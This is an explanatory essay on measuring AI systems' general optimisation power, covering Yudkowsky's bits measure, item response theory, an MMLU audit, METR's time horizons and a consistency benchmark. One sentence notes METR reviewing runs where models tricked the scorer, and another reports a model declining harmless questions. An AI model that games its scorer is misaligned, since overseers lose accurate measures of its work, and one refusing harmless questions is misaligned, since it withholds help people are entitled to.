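# Measuring general optimisation power: proposed measures and their validity

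## What would it mean to measure optimisation power in general?

Optimisation power is how strongly a system moves outcomes towards those that rank higher by some goal. Most people who try to measure it work on artificial intelligence and want to compare systems built in different ways for different jobs, but the idea applies equally to a person, a company or natural selection. Optimisation power has no agreed unit. Researchers have many scores for particular tasks, and have proposed several ways to derive a measure for tasks in general, either from such scores or from first principles.

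Chess shows why that step is hard. The chess engine Stockfish had a rating of 3652 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). No human can match it, but it can only play chess. General-purpose language models can translate a contract or write software, and they also play chess, though less well. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated such models from 32 games each against engines of varying strength. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro was rated 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 on the scale used by the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. Nobody can say whether the engine or the language model is the more powerful optimiser without first specifying what is being compared.

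### Outcomes, goals and baselines

Suppose a program chooses the route for a parcel that can arrive on any of eight days, and the goal is early delivery. The possible outcomes are the arrival days, ranked from day one (best) to day eight (worst). This ranking is called a preference ordering, and it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. Optimisation means moving the actual outcome up that ordering.

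Judging whether the program changed the outcome also requires a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the program did nothing. Suppose that without the program, the depot picks a van at random and all eight days are equally likely. With the program running, the parcel arrives on day two, the second-best outcome. The chance of doing at least as well without the program was two in eight.

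The set-up follows *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), which allows the baseline to be either what one expects if nobody acts or what one expects if the agent takes some default action. The choice matters. If the depot already delivers within two days nine times out of ten, a day-two delivery required very little optimisation and is weak evidence that the program did anything.

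An ordering of outcomes is not enough when the program must choose between gambles. Suppose one road delivers the parcel on day two for certain, while another is equally likely to deliver it on day one or day three. If the parcel holds a medicine that spoils after two days, the sender might value delivery on days one, two and three at 100, 95 and 20. The uncertain road is then worth 60 on average, so the certain road, worth 95, is better. A sender who has little use for the parcel after day one might value the same days at 100, 30 and 20. The certain road is then worth only 30, so this sender prefers the uncertain road, even though both senders rank the days in the same order.

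A utility function distinguishes them because it also measures how much better one outcome is than another. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying the first sender's figures by five and adding three gives 503, 478 and 103, but the drop from day two to day three is still fifteen times the drop from day one to day two, and every choice between gambles stays the same. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out that only such ratios of differences are meaningful. This causes problems for any measure that uses utilities.

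### Four things to measure

One option is to measure the result in a single case. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky does this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His score is how improbable an outcome at least as good would have been without optimisation, expressed in bits (base-two logarithmic units). But a good result can come from bad judgement, as an example in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) shows. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern may say no and survive.

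So one might instead measure a capacity, meaning what a system tends to achieve over many cases of one kind. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take a step towards this by scoring an action on the average of all the outcomes it might lead to, which removes luck from the score. A chess rating does something similar over many games, but it measures only skill at chess. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him, would be useless until people had reworked it.

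Legg and Hutter define intelligence by capacity across domains, writing that it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is whatever the agent acts on and receives signals from, and one of those signals, the reward, indicates how well the agent is doing. Getting a single number from this definition requires deciding how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem, which human intelligence tests also have.

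Some schemes avoid the weighting by reporting depth and breadth separately. The best known, "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, grades performance against people. As summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. A second axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places Stockfish at the top narrow level and early ChatGPT at the lowest general level, which repeats the chess contrast without resolving it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality is a matter of degree and proposed five levels based on how many kinds of task an agent masters.

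Breadth is also hard to measure on its own. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) considers measuring it by how little a system's results vary from task to task, but a system that fails at every task would then count as perfectly general. A narrow system isn't necessarily weak. In *Domain-limited optimization*, the research group Dovetail treats the size of a system's domain as one of several dimensions of strength, and speculates that a system could be arbitrarily strong within a small domain and fairly safe because the domain is small.

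The remaining target is capacity per unit of resource, meaning how much a system achieves for the time, computing power or materials it uses. Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" covers both this target and breadth. He means it as a definition of intelligence, and in the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power* he declines to equate intelligence with raw power in some arbitrary domain. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention resources, though Yudkowsky counts it among the closest to his own. If two systems reach the same results in the same environments but one uses a thousand times the resources, they are equally intelligent by Legg and Hutter's wording but not by Yudkowsky's.

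Measuring optimisation power in general means measuring a system's capacity to optimise across domains. A result in one case, or a rating in one domain, is at most evidence about that capacity. Whether to count the resources a system uses against it is a separate decision.

### When a score counts as a measure

In psychological testing, a construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the scores as measures of that attribute. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. For example, there is good evidence that a chess rating measures strength at chess, but almost none that it measures general optimisation power.

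Such readings go wrong in two main ways. The test may leave out part of the construct, as a set of tests made up entirely of board games would, or the scores may depend on something other than the construct. Peh and colleagues worry about the second problem in examinations where candidates may use an AI assistant, because someone who pastes in the question and submits the reply can score as well as a skilled user. The mark then measures the assistant's ability. In tests of optimisation power, the other factor is usually the ease of the task. If every parcel in a city arrives the next day whatever anyone does, all routing programs get full marks, including one that does nothing.

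Convergent and discriminant validity are two kinds of evidence that a measure captures general optimisation power. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same attribute. For example, two measures of general power, one built from games and another from software tasks, should rank systems in roughly the same order. Discriminant validity is difference from measures of other attributes. If a proposed measure of power rose and fell exactly with the number of test questions a system had already seen, it would be measuring exposure to the questions instead of power.

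A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast results outside the test, as IQ scores forecast school performance. This requires a criterion, meaning a result worth forecasting, and Legg and Hutter show how badly the choice of criterion can go wrong. Nobody is sure what an intelligence test for animals should predict, and if the criterion were number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. The choice is only a little easier for AI systems, because profit and influence over events reflect the resources a system's owners gave it as well as its abilities.

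Forecasting performance in a real domain from a test takes two inferences, and each needs its own support. The first is from the tasks in the test to other tasks of the same sort, and the second is from those tasks to performance in the real domain. Even the first, smaller inference is unreliable in people. Peh and colleagues report that performance on one practical task only weakly predicts performance on another, so a dependable score requires many tasks.

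Yudkowsky asks for more than this. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he wants a measure that isn't built around humans, and imagines the Wright brothers trying to design an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. He also wants the measure to credit creative shortcuts. Plucking the opponent's queen off the board is illegal in chess, but outside the game an equivalent move may be the cleverest one available. And he wants to infer a system's goals from its behaviour rather than assume them at the start. He concedes that these demands conflict with having an operational test, and he gives up the test, which is a serious loss. On his account, nobody can compute exact optimisation power for a real-world problem. He replies that an uncomputable standard can still guide rougher methods, much as ideal probability theory guides practical statistics, and this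 seems right. But people actually use the rougher methods, so the validity of those methods has to be shown separately.

### Rankings, equal steps and a true zero

Even a valid measure may not support all the arithmetic that could be done with its numbers. On an ordinal scale, such as a preference ordering or a set of levels like "Competent" and "Virtuoso", only the order means anything. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that if states are only ordered, a run of them can be summarised only by a quantile, such as the median, because there is nothing to add up. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores an AI model's coverage of each cognitive domain as 0, 0.5 or 1, describes the scale as ordinal, and then combines the scores into a single figure for generality. That figure makes sense only if the step from no coverage to partial coverage is as large as the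 step from partial to full, which an ordinal scale cannot establish.

On an interval scale equal differences do have equal meaning. Chess ratings come close. In the standard Elo formula the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where *d* is the gap between the two ratings. Bhaskar and colleagues built a chess-playing language model, Queen, with an estimated rating of 2697. It leads GPT-5.6-Sol by 626 points, which gives an expected score of 97.4%, and leads Gemini-3.1-Pro by 496, which gives 94.6%. Only the gap enters the formula. Add a thousand points to every rating and no forecast changes, so a player rated 2400 is in no sense twice as good as one rated 1200. For the same reason one cannot subtract Gemini's 2201 from Stockfish's 3652, because the two lists fix their zero points separately.

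Utilities are also interval numbers, and each system's utilities have their own zero and unit. Yudkowsky, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, therefore rejects the average utility a system achieves as a measure of its intelligence. It could be used to compare one system with itself on different days, but not to compare two systems that want different things.

Saying that one system is twice as powerful as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. The original intelligence quotient looked like a ratio scale, since a ten-year-old who performed like a twelve-year-old had a mental age of twelve and an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since dropped the idea of mental age, and a modern IQ only places a person within a population whose mean is set at 100. Legg and Hutter want an absolute measure for machines. They think a relative score would suit machines badly because some may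 outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population changes with every advance in technology.

Yudkowsky is less confident. He says that once the comparison accounts for resources, he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked. Stockfish and a language model seem to be such a pair, since each outperforms the other at some tasks, and ranking them with a single number requires a judgement about how much chess matters.

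Proposals for better measures fall into several families. Some adjust success rates for the difficulty of the tasks. Some measure how improbable an outcome was, or how much better it was than the baseline. Others average performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, or use the length of the shortest adequate program as the measure. Still others look for a common factor behind scores on many benchmarks, or test systems on tasks unlike any they were prepared for.

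## Can success on one benchmark show how powerful a system is?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, or items, with a rule for scoring them. The share of items a system solves depends on how able the system is and how hard the items are, so the share alone doesn't show how able the system is. A system that solves 40% of one benchmark may be stronger than a system that solves 90% of another.

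### Separating ability from difficulty

Examiners met this problem long before AI researchers did, because no two exam papers are equally hard. Their remedy is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together, from the record of who solved what. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

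A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Rearranging the formula shows that ability equals the item's difficulty plus ln(*P*/(1−*P*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

Suppose system A solves 90% of a set of items of difficulty 0. Its odds of success are nine to one, so its ability is 0 + ln 9, or about 2.2. System B solves only 40% of a set of difficulty 3. Its odds are two to three, so its ability is 3 + ln(2/3), or about 2.6. B is more able despite its lower score. The model predicts that if they swapped tests, B would solve 93% of the easy set and A only 31% of the hard one.

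This is the Elo formula for chess, with items in place of opponents and a different unit. As with chess ratings, only the differences between scores are meaningful, so it makes no sense to say that B is 18% more able than A.

The example treated the two difficulties as known, but estimating them from test results requires some systems to attempt both sets. If A saw only the easy set, B saw only the hard set and no other system attempted both, the results would fit equally well whether the hard set's difficulty was 3, 0 or −3. More testing on the same plan wouldn't help. If no system takes both tests, the difficulties must come from another source (discussed in a later section), such as how long people need for each task or how complex the task is.

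The one-parameter model also assumes that a single number describes each system, so if A's ability is higher than B's, A must be more likely to succeed on every item. Stockfish and a language model break this assumption because each is better than the other at some tasks. Similar systems tested on similar tasks may come close enough to satisfying it, but researchers have to check this for each benchmark.

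### Floors and ceilings

Even when the difficulty of each item is known, a benchmark measures ability precisely only within a limited range. With *n* items of equal difficulty, the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(*nP*(1−*P*)), where *P* is the probability that the system solves an item. The error is smallest when the system solves half the items. On 100 items, it is 0.2 for a system that solves 50 and 0.7 for a system that solves 98. Near the ceiling, small differences in score correspond to large differences in ability. Solving one more item in a hundred, to go from 98% to 99%, takes as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 67%. If a system solves every item or none, its ability has no finite estimate.

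The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and collaborators (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that language models score above 90% on popular tests, and they introduce a much harder one, Humanity's Last Exam, in response.

A test can still be useful when a few models get perfect scores. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In ceiling saturation, the best two or three models score about 95% or more, but the test may still separate the others. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%, and the test no longer separates the models. On the mathematics benchmark MATH 500, GPT-4.1 scores 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. When asked to write short formal proofs that a computer could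 check, the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49% respectively.

They take the wider spread of scores as evidence that the proof task is a better test, but it could also mean that the task measures a different ability, such as fluency in an unfamiliar notation. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, slightly above the company's o3 model, but scored 6% on one of the proof-writing tasks against o3's 22%. Either the competition was too easy to reveal o3's lead or o3 is better specifically at proofs, and these scores can't show which.

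### Guesses, leaks and wrong answer keys

On a test with four options per question, a system that guesses every answer gets a quarter of them right on average. If it knows a fraction *p* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75*p*. A score of 40% then means it knows 20% of the answers, and a score of 55% means it knows 40%.

Leaked test items, a problem called contamination, raise scores by the same arithmetic as guessing. Suppose a system would solve 60% of fresh items, but a quarter of the test was in its training data and it has memorised those answers. It will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%. Test-makers can correct for guessing because they know how many options each question has, but they rarely know how much of a test has leaked, or into which systems' training data. A leaked item also has no single difficulty value, because it is easy for a system that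 has memorised it and still hard for the others.

Requiring free-form answers removes most lucky guesses, but it doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that scoring only the final answer inflates results, since models sometimes reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. The answer key may also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 free-form physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, in which 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A flawless physicist might score only 84% on those questions, and a higher score would be suspicious because it would require matching incorrect reference answers.

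### An audit of MMLU

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is one of the tests on which models now exceed 90%. It has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and people widely treat its single percentage as a measure of general ability. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, examined that reading with item response theory. They took the answers of 1,000 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), about 14 million responses in all, and fitted a two-parameter model:

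$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability.

The difficulty estimates were very stable. When Paquin and Jain estimated them separately from two random groups of 500 models, the two sets correlated at 0.992. The difficulties ranged from −5.00 to 7.12, while the models' abilities ranged only from −2.02 to 3.14, so the easiest and hardest items gave little information about any model. Nine measures of textual complexity explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty, and even a neural network that read the whole item, including the answer options, could predict only about 13%, so the difficulty of MMLU items mostly has to be estimated from models' answers.

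Paquin and Jain then asked whether the test measures one ability or several. They followed the test designers' division of the questions into science and mathematics subjects (STEM) and everything else, and estimated a separate ability for each part. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, which is below 1 by more than chance would explain, and estimating two abilities predicted withheld answers better than estimating one. Nearly 78% of the questions fall outside STEM, so the overall score gives more weight to the other subjects. Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 22% drop out of the top 50 when only STEM questions count.

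They conclude that MMLU conflates factual recall with reasoning and favours recall, but their own controls give that conclusion only modest support. The STEM questions displaced 22% of the top 50, random sets of equally many questions displaced 14%, and random blocks of whole subjects also displaced 22%. The displacement therefore seems to come more from testing on any particular group of subjects than from a special gap between recall and reasoning. A correlation of 0.965 also means that one number comes close to describing both abilities across these models. However, the models range from 3 million to 180 billion parameters, and almost any two skills will correlate across so wide a range. The audit included no closed frontier models.

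The audit also shows how guessing can produce a spurious finding. Paquin and Jain measured how steeply each model's accuracy fell as STEM questions required longer chains of reasoning. Accuracy appeared to fall more steeply for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. But a weak model that already scores near 25%, the level expected from guessing, can't fall much further. When Paquin and Jain simulated models with that guessing floor and no other difference in how the models handled longer chains, the correlation was −0.90, stronger than in the real data. Once they built the floor into the response model, only a very small effect remained.

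### METR's time horizon

The difficulty estimates for MMLU's questions come from AI systems' results. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

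METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The AI model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools, and reviewers look for runs that tricked the scorer instead of doing the work. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

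$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where *t* is the human time. This is the one-parameter model in another form, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty, so that every doubling of the time counts as an equal step. In METR's original version the slope *β* can differ between models. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero.

For a model with *β* = 0.6 and a horizon of two hours, the curve predicts a 65% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. The chance reaches 80% only on tasks that take people 24 minutes or less. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR notes that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

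*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports estimates from early 2026 that put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the twelve-hour figure literally and attributes the problem to a nearly saturated test. Few tasks in the suite were long enough that the model failed them, and many of the longest had human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. The problem persisted even though METR (2026) had just enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

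In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

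The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut some of them by up to 20% and affected older models less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) looked at errors in the human times. METR's method ignores human attempts that failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected when an error multiplies all the horizons by roughly the same factor. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time more. For instance, METR might have given its harder tasks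 to its stronger professionals, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

### Is human time a fair measure of difficulty for a machine?

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, with success criteria that a program can check. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, so a "two-hour" task is one that a new hire or contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would be quicker. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work.

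The November update included some harder cases. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The time a task takes a person can also be a poor guide to its difficulty. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take a thousand hours, but they are no harder than one such problem. METR therefore counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and tries to include only long tasks that nobody could easily split up.

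Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the assumption directly for the software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' successes and failures. They also estimated from the data how that difficulty depends on human time, instead of assuming that every doubling adds the same amount. Overall, longer tasks were harder for AI, and the relation was close to METR's straight line, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. So a model whose horizon went from 3 minutes to 30 had improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both changes are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

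The new curve predicted results on withheld tasks better than METR's did, but the improvement was mostly for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Current models are far beyond the flat stretch, but Nguyen and Fithian worry that the line may not be straight for longer tasks either. If 40-hour and 200-hour tasks were about equally hard for AI, a model's horizon could jump from 40 to 200 hours with hardly any gain in ability. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks in the whole suite that had no valid timing, and Cotra reports that the long tasks relied on guesses more often than the rest.

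Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from their model without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So METR's numbers probably do rank models by their ability at this kind of software task, but expressing that ability in hours is doubtful. A twelve-hour horizon may be a poor guide to how well a model does on tasks that take people twelve hours.

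Outside software, the time a task takes humans can fail to predict whether models can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time barely predicted which video-understanding tasks models could do, and a later study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Comparisons with humans also depend on which people are tested. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that such comparisons mix the difficulty of the items with the choice of human sample, which is often whoever was easy to recruit. They would rate an item by the share of the world's population that could solve it. On a base-ten scale, an item that one person in a hundred can solve is at level 2. No test has sampled the world's population, so they use a language model to extrapolate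 from the groups that have taken tests, and the scale therefore depends on how well the model can estimate the rest of the population's results.

Romero and colleagues maintain that human and machine errors correlate, given a good proxy for difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of short questions that most people find easy, provides the clearest counter-evidence. People were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation, while AI models showed the reverse order. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. Part of this may be due to how the questions were chosen, since at least one model had to fail each of them. Even so, a scale based on human performance could easily rate an image question as easier than an arithmetic question when every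 current model does better on the arithmetic. Difficulty for humans seems to be a reasonable guide to difficulty for AI within one kind of work, such as software, but an unreliable one for comparing different kinds.

### What an average hides

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times and published only 112 to limit leaks.

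The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times, sixteen correct answers in all. If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of its six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn at random are all correct is

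$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

so a single failure in six cuts that chance from 1 to one third. Multiplying the figures for the four questions gives the score for the family. By this standard the best five models averaged 86%.

| Model | Single try | All sixteen correct | Mathematics and algorithms, all sixteen | Vision, all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
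| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

Some of the drop is arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success on every attempt, it would get sixteen in a row right only 70% of the time. It does so 92% of the time because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong repeatedly. Two models with the same average can therefore be very different to work with. One might fail the same 3% of questions every time, so a user could learn to avoid them, while the other might fail unpredictably on 3% of attempts at any question. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

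METR's 50% point hides the same distinction. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only the time a task takes humans mattered. A model's result is therefore far easier to predict from the particular task than from its length.

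The 86% figure doesn't show how often models fail at everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their test panel had got wrong, so the exam measures reliability on known weak spots. The figure also has no human equivalent, because volunteers attempted only the original questions, once each rather than sixteen times, and without a calculator. They averaged 91%, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Refusals count as failures, although declining a harmless question is little evidence of whether a model could have answered it. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and without those refusals its consistency score would have been 67% instead of 63%.

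Averaging over subjects can obscure differences between systems as much as averaging over attempts. In the table, Gemini 4 Hydrogen is ten points more consistent than Claude Fable 5.2 in mathematics and more than fourteen points less consistent in vision. Near the bottom of the full ranking, GPT-6 Luna beats Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite overall, by 26% to 19%. Luna is far ahead on reasoning and language, with 52% against 17%, but behind on mathematics and algorithms, with 30% against 47%. The margins of error are wide, since only 18 families test reasoning and language. If the reversal is real, no single ability score can describe both models, and which one scores higher overall depends on how many questions of each kind the exam contains.

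## Can power be measured by how improbable the outcome was?

Yudkowsky measures optimisation power by the improbability of the outcome, in bits. Unlike estimates of a benchmark's difficulty, which depend on which people or AI models have attempted it, this measure doesn't require other test-takers. In principle, it could put winning a chess game, delivering a parcel early and developing a new drug on one scale.

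### From outcomes to bits

Yudkowsky introduced the measure in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. To apply it, rank the possible outcomes by the goal. Add up the baseline probabilities of the outcome achieved and of all others at least as good, then take the negative base-two logarithm of the total:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

Here *x* is the outcome achieved, *p*(*y*) is the baseline probability of outcome *y*, and $y \succeq x$ means that *y* ranks at least as high as *x*. The parcel arrived on the second-best of eight equally likely days, so the sum is two in eight and the routing program scores 2 bits. Each further bit halves the chance of matching or beating the result by luck. Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a one-in-a-million result, which scores log₂(1,000,000), or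 about 19.9 bits.

When the number of outcomes is finite, Yudkowsky suggests counting them. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that this can go wrong if the list includes a vast number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break, each in a different way, all ranked below the ordinary ones. Every system, including one that does nothing, then appears to have hit a tiny target. Using baseline probabilities instead of counts solves this, because the impossible outcomes have zero probability and don't affect the score.

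Bits add up across independent outcomes, because independent probabilities multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Suppose a puzzle has eight equally likely positions, only one of which is solved. A machine that always solves it scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and the machine solves it again, there are 64 equally likely pairs of positions, and only one pair has both solved, so the machine now scores 6 bits.

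A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* found it odd that a machine should become more powerful by doing the same job twice. The 6 bits measure the total optimisation across both attempts, and dividing by two gives 3 bits per attempt. Dovetail distinguishes the total from the power by using "optimization power" only for the amount of optimisation done per unit of time.

Adding bits also assumes that each part of the result counts separately. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), the researcher Alex Altair ranks three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences contain at least two. If each coin were instead scored separately for landing heads, two heads would score 2 bits.

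Luck affects a small sample. Suppose another machine leaves the puzzle nearly solved twice and solves it once. It earns 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.3. If it would solve the puzzle 99.99% of the time in the long run, the sample was unlucky and its real average is just under 3. The remedy is to average over an action's possible outcomes, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's follow-up, *Optimisation measures*, writes as

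$$\text{OP} = -\sum_x q(x)\,\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

where *q*(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x* when the system acts.

This average is zero only if the worst outcome is certain, so even a useless system scores above zero. A routing program with no effect on the eight equally likely days would average about 1.1 bits per parcel, or 109 bits over a hundred parcels. Altair also notices that a system can score about a bit without optimising anything, and prefers to score the change between two states. Moving from the middle of the ranking, worth 1 bit, to the top eighth, worth 3, counts as 2 bits of optimisation, and not moving counts as none. Without a correction like this, a large total may only mean that a system had many tasks.

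### Surprise as evidence of an optimiser

Yudkowsky calls the measure Bayesian because the score is how surprised an observer should be by such a good outcome if no optimiser were present. The greater the surprise, the stronger the evidence that there was one. Suppose a visitor finds ten books in alphabetical order. Ten books can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so the result scores 21.8 bits. If the visitor had put the odds at a thousand to one against anyone having sorted the shelf, and assumed that anyone who sorted it would do so alphabetically, the odds are now about 3,600 to one that someone sorted it.

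That calculation used two probabilities, and the score gives only one. The visitor also had to judge how likely the result was if someone had sorted the books. A commenter compares the bare score to a *p*-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, but it matters more for detecting optimisers than for measuring a system already known to be there.

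Anyone who infers optimisation from an improbable outcome must also avoid choosing the goal afterwards. Any sequence of thirty coin flips can score 30 bits if it is ranked above all others once the flips are known. Yudkowsky proposes positing a goal only if stating it shortens the description of what happens. A random-looking sequence fails this test because describing it as a goal takes as many bits as describing the sequence itself. Alphabetical order on a bookshelf passes because the same short rule would predict the arrangement of a much longer shelf. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns a similar idea into a procedure. For example, it supposes that a mouse wants cheese, works out how such a mouse should move, and measures how well this predicts the mouse's actual movements.

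### Easy tasks with high scores

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Yudkowsky with two tasks that each require a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so the string must be all zeros or all ones. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Ord supposes that millions of times more strings qualify, so success scores lower. But producing a good song takes far more time and computing power than printing ten million zeros, which needs only a few lines of code.

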